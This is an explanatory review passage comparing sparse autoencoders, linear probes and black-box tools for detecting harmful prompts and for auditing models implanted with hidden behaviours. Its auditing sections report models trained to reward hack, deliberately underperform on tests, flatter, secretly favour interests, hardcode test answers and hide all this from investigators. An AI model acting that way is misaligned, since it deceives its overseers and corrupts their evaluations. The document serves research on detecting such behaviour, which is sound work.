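In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes. Both methods use the same activations, but only linear probes need labelled examples to find a direction. The experiment therefore compares ways of finding directions, not levels of access to the model.

The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. To make this harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's safety training) to some harmful requests, and put some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

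The team wrongly predicted that autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, reasoning that a probe restricted to a few features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. On *AxBench*'s detection scale, the ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

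This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals.

The autoencoder did help the team find a fault in its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such differences probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the final scores slightly understate the autoencoder's contribution. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could expose similar faults. They also tested probes on many datasets, and the probes built on autoencoder features beat the others only occasionally.

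Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating the DeepMind result as a test of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and that hypothesis could be false for reasons unrelated to autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that researchers need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if they can't do this and probes can. The team had decided to reduce its work on autoencoders because of several other failures as well.

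Marks seems right that a probing contest can't measure how well an autoencoder decomposes a network. But more direct tests haven't been encouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Another reader suggested that the autoencoder might have found the model's own concept, which is close to harmful intent but not quite what the labellers had in mind. The reader thought that predicting what the model does next, such as whether it refuses, would be a fairer test. On a dataset labelled by people, a method scores well by finding the concept those people chose, even if the model uses a slightly different one.

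Marks also questioned whether the winning probe counts as interpretability. If researchers use a probe only to classify prompts and never examine its direction, he would call it an ordinary machine learning baseline. On that view, its success suggests that interpretability is needed less often than people thought, rather than that concept-based interpretability beats mechanistic interpretability. He expects interpretability to be most useful when nobody has labelled examples that isolate the unwanted behaviour. His example was a classifier for biographies that had learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues reduced this reliance by removing autoencoder features they judged irrelevant, without using labels for gender. Simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, and he accepts that this makes the example less impressive.

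### Looking for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to behave badly and hide it, and other people try to discover what it does. In the game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, the model had learned to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective.

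This result may not be a clear success for looking inside a model. Marks later said that searching by meaning, which uses no interpretability, had proved a good baseline in the game. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised. The kind of access mattered more in another 2025 game, in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access wasn't enough to identify those models.

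People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic researchers therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the Anthropic game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, by training some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

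The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each test it received one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Black-box sampling tools that the agent used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same tools, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
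| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The sampling tools change how the model receives text. For example, they let the agent write the first words of the model's reply, or have the model write the user's next message. These tools made no difference on their own but were the most successful when a helper model wrote the prompts.

The five white-box tools helped on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, averaging 46.9% compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stronger training, they averaged 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone, however the model had learned its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but on a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions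 about another model's activations, raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper raised it to 15.

The agent found other behaviours only with black-box tools. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this. When the helper made the models write users' messages, the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

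Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent could fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Honesty steering was harmful partly because the steered models confessed to things they hadn't done, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

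### When models don't explain themselves

A white-box tool may appear useful only because the investigators didn't ask the model the right questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and describe an experiment designed to control for it. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions about inputs with ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies were trained to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain it.

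Each method received the same ten random inputs and the model's decisions on them. Some methods also received the model's explanation or the output of a white-box tool. GPT-5.1 used this material to guess the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to new inputs.

When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which turns a middle layer's activations into predicted words) gave no reliable benefit. The gradients mostly reflected which fields affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input. A simple form of saliency therefore did better here than circuit analysis, which Olah had contrasted with saliency.

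Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let *D* be the observed inputs and decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision about it. The best possible gain in accuracy from adding *W* is at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* measures how much *W* tells us about *Y* when we already know everything else. The politeness network shows what this means. It can receive only eight different inputs, so someone who has seen its label for all eight can predict every decision. Even a perfect account of the circuit would add nothing to the score.

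*Pando* is limited because the investigators couldn't choose their ten inputs. A black-box researcher would normally change one field at a time and see how the decision changes, much as LIME removes words. The experiment shows that gradients add useful information to a small random sample, but it doesn't show that they beat a well-planned set of black-box tests.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had implanted. The researchers' system collected odd responses from language models, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour then occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30.

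Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It received the original conversation, and in some tests it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two main models, nor did they improve predictions made by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

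The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. For the tool that writes descriptions, the output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This fits the earlier distinction between finding what a network represents and finding what it uses. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow steering or activation patching, because an intervention could nearly run the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. Their finding therefore applies to tools that only read activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists making mechanistic tools more useful to agents such as Claude as an open challenge.

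### What the scores depend on

None of these experiments compares one whole approach with another. Gradients were the most useful white-box signal in *Pando*, but in *AxBench* the two gradient-based methods were the worst at detecting concepts, with scores of 0.426 and 0.246. How well gradients did on one benchmark therefore doesn't predict how well they did on the other.

Results also depend on how much effort goes into each tool. In *AuditBench*, giving the black-box tools a helper model raised success by about 17 to 23 percentage points, more than any average gain from white-box access. The helper could write new prompts to follow up a suspicion, while the agent saw autoencoder features from only 50 fixed, general prompts. An autoencoder with similar help might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that a more capable investigator might also make better use of the evidence.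 But when Karvonen and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for their tools, there was no gain.

Probes had another advantage in *AxBench* and the DeepMind study, which trained them on labelled examples of the target concept. Sparse autoencoders don't use such labels and are meant partly for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Auditing is a fairer test of that ability because the investigator doesn't know the answer. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in auditing on average, so the lack of labels can't fully explain their poor results.

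How researchers make the models also affects which tools do better. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces inside a network, which would favour white-box tools. Black-box tools benefit when a model's outputs readily describe what it has learned. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models with an implanted bias described it in their outputs and how often black-box audits succeeded. It isn't clear which of these models, if any, resemble one that developed a harmful goal during ordinary training.

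Finally, a method can get a perfect score with a false explanation. If every polite message in a dataset were long and every other message short, a probe that read only h₃ would detect politeness without error, even though the politeness network ignores h₃. The probe would score at least as well on that dataset as someone who understood the whole circuit.
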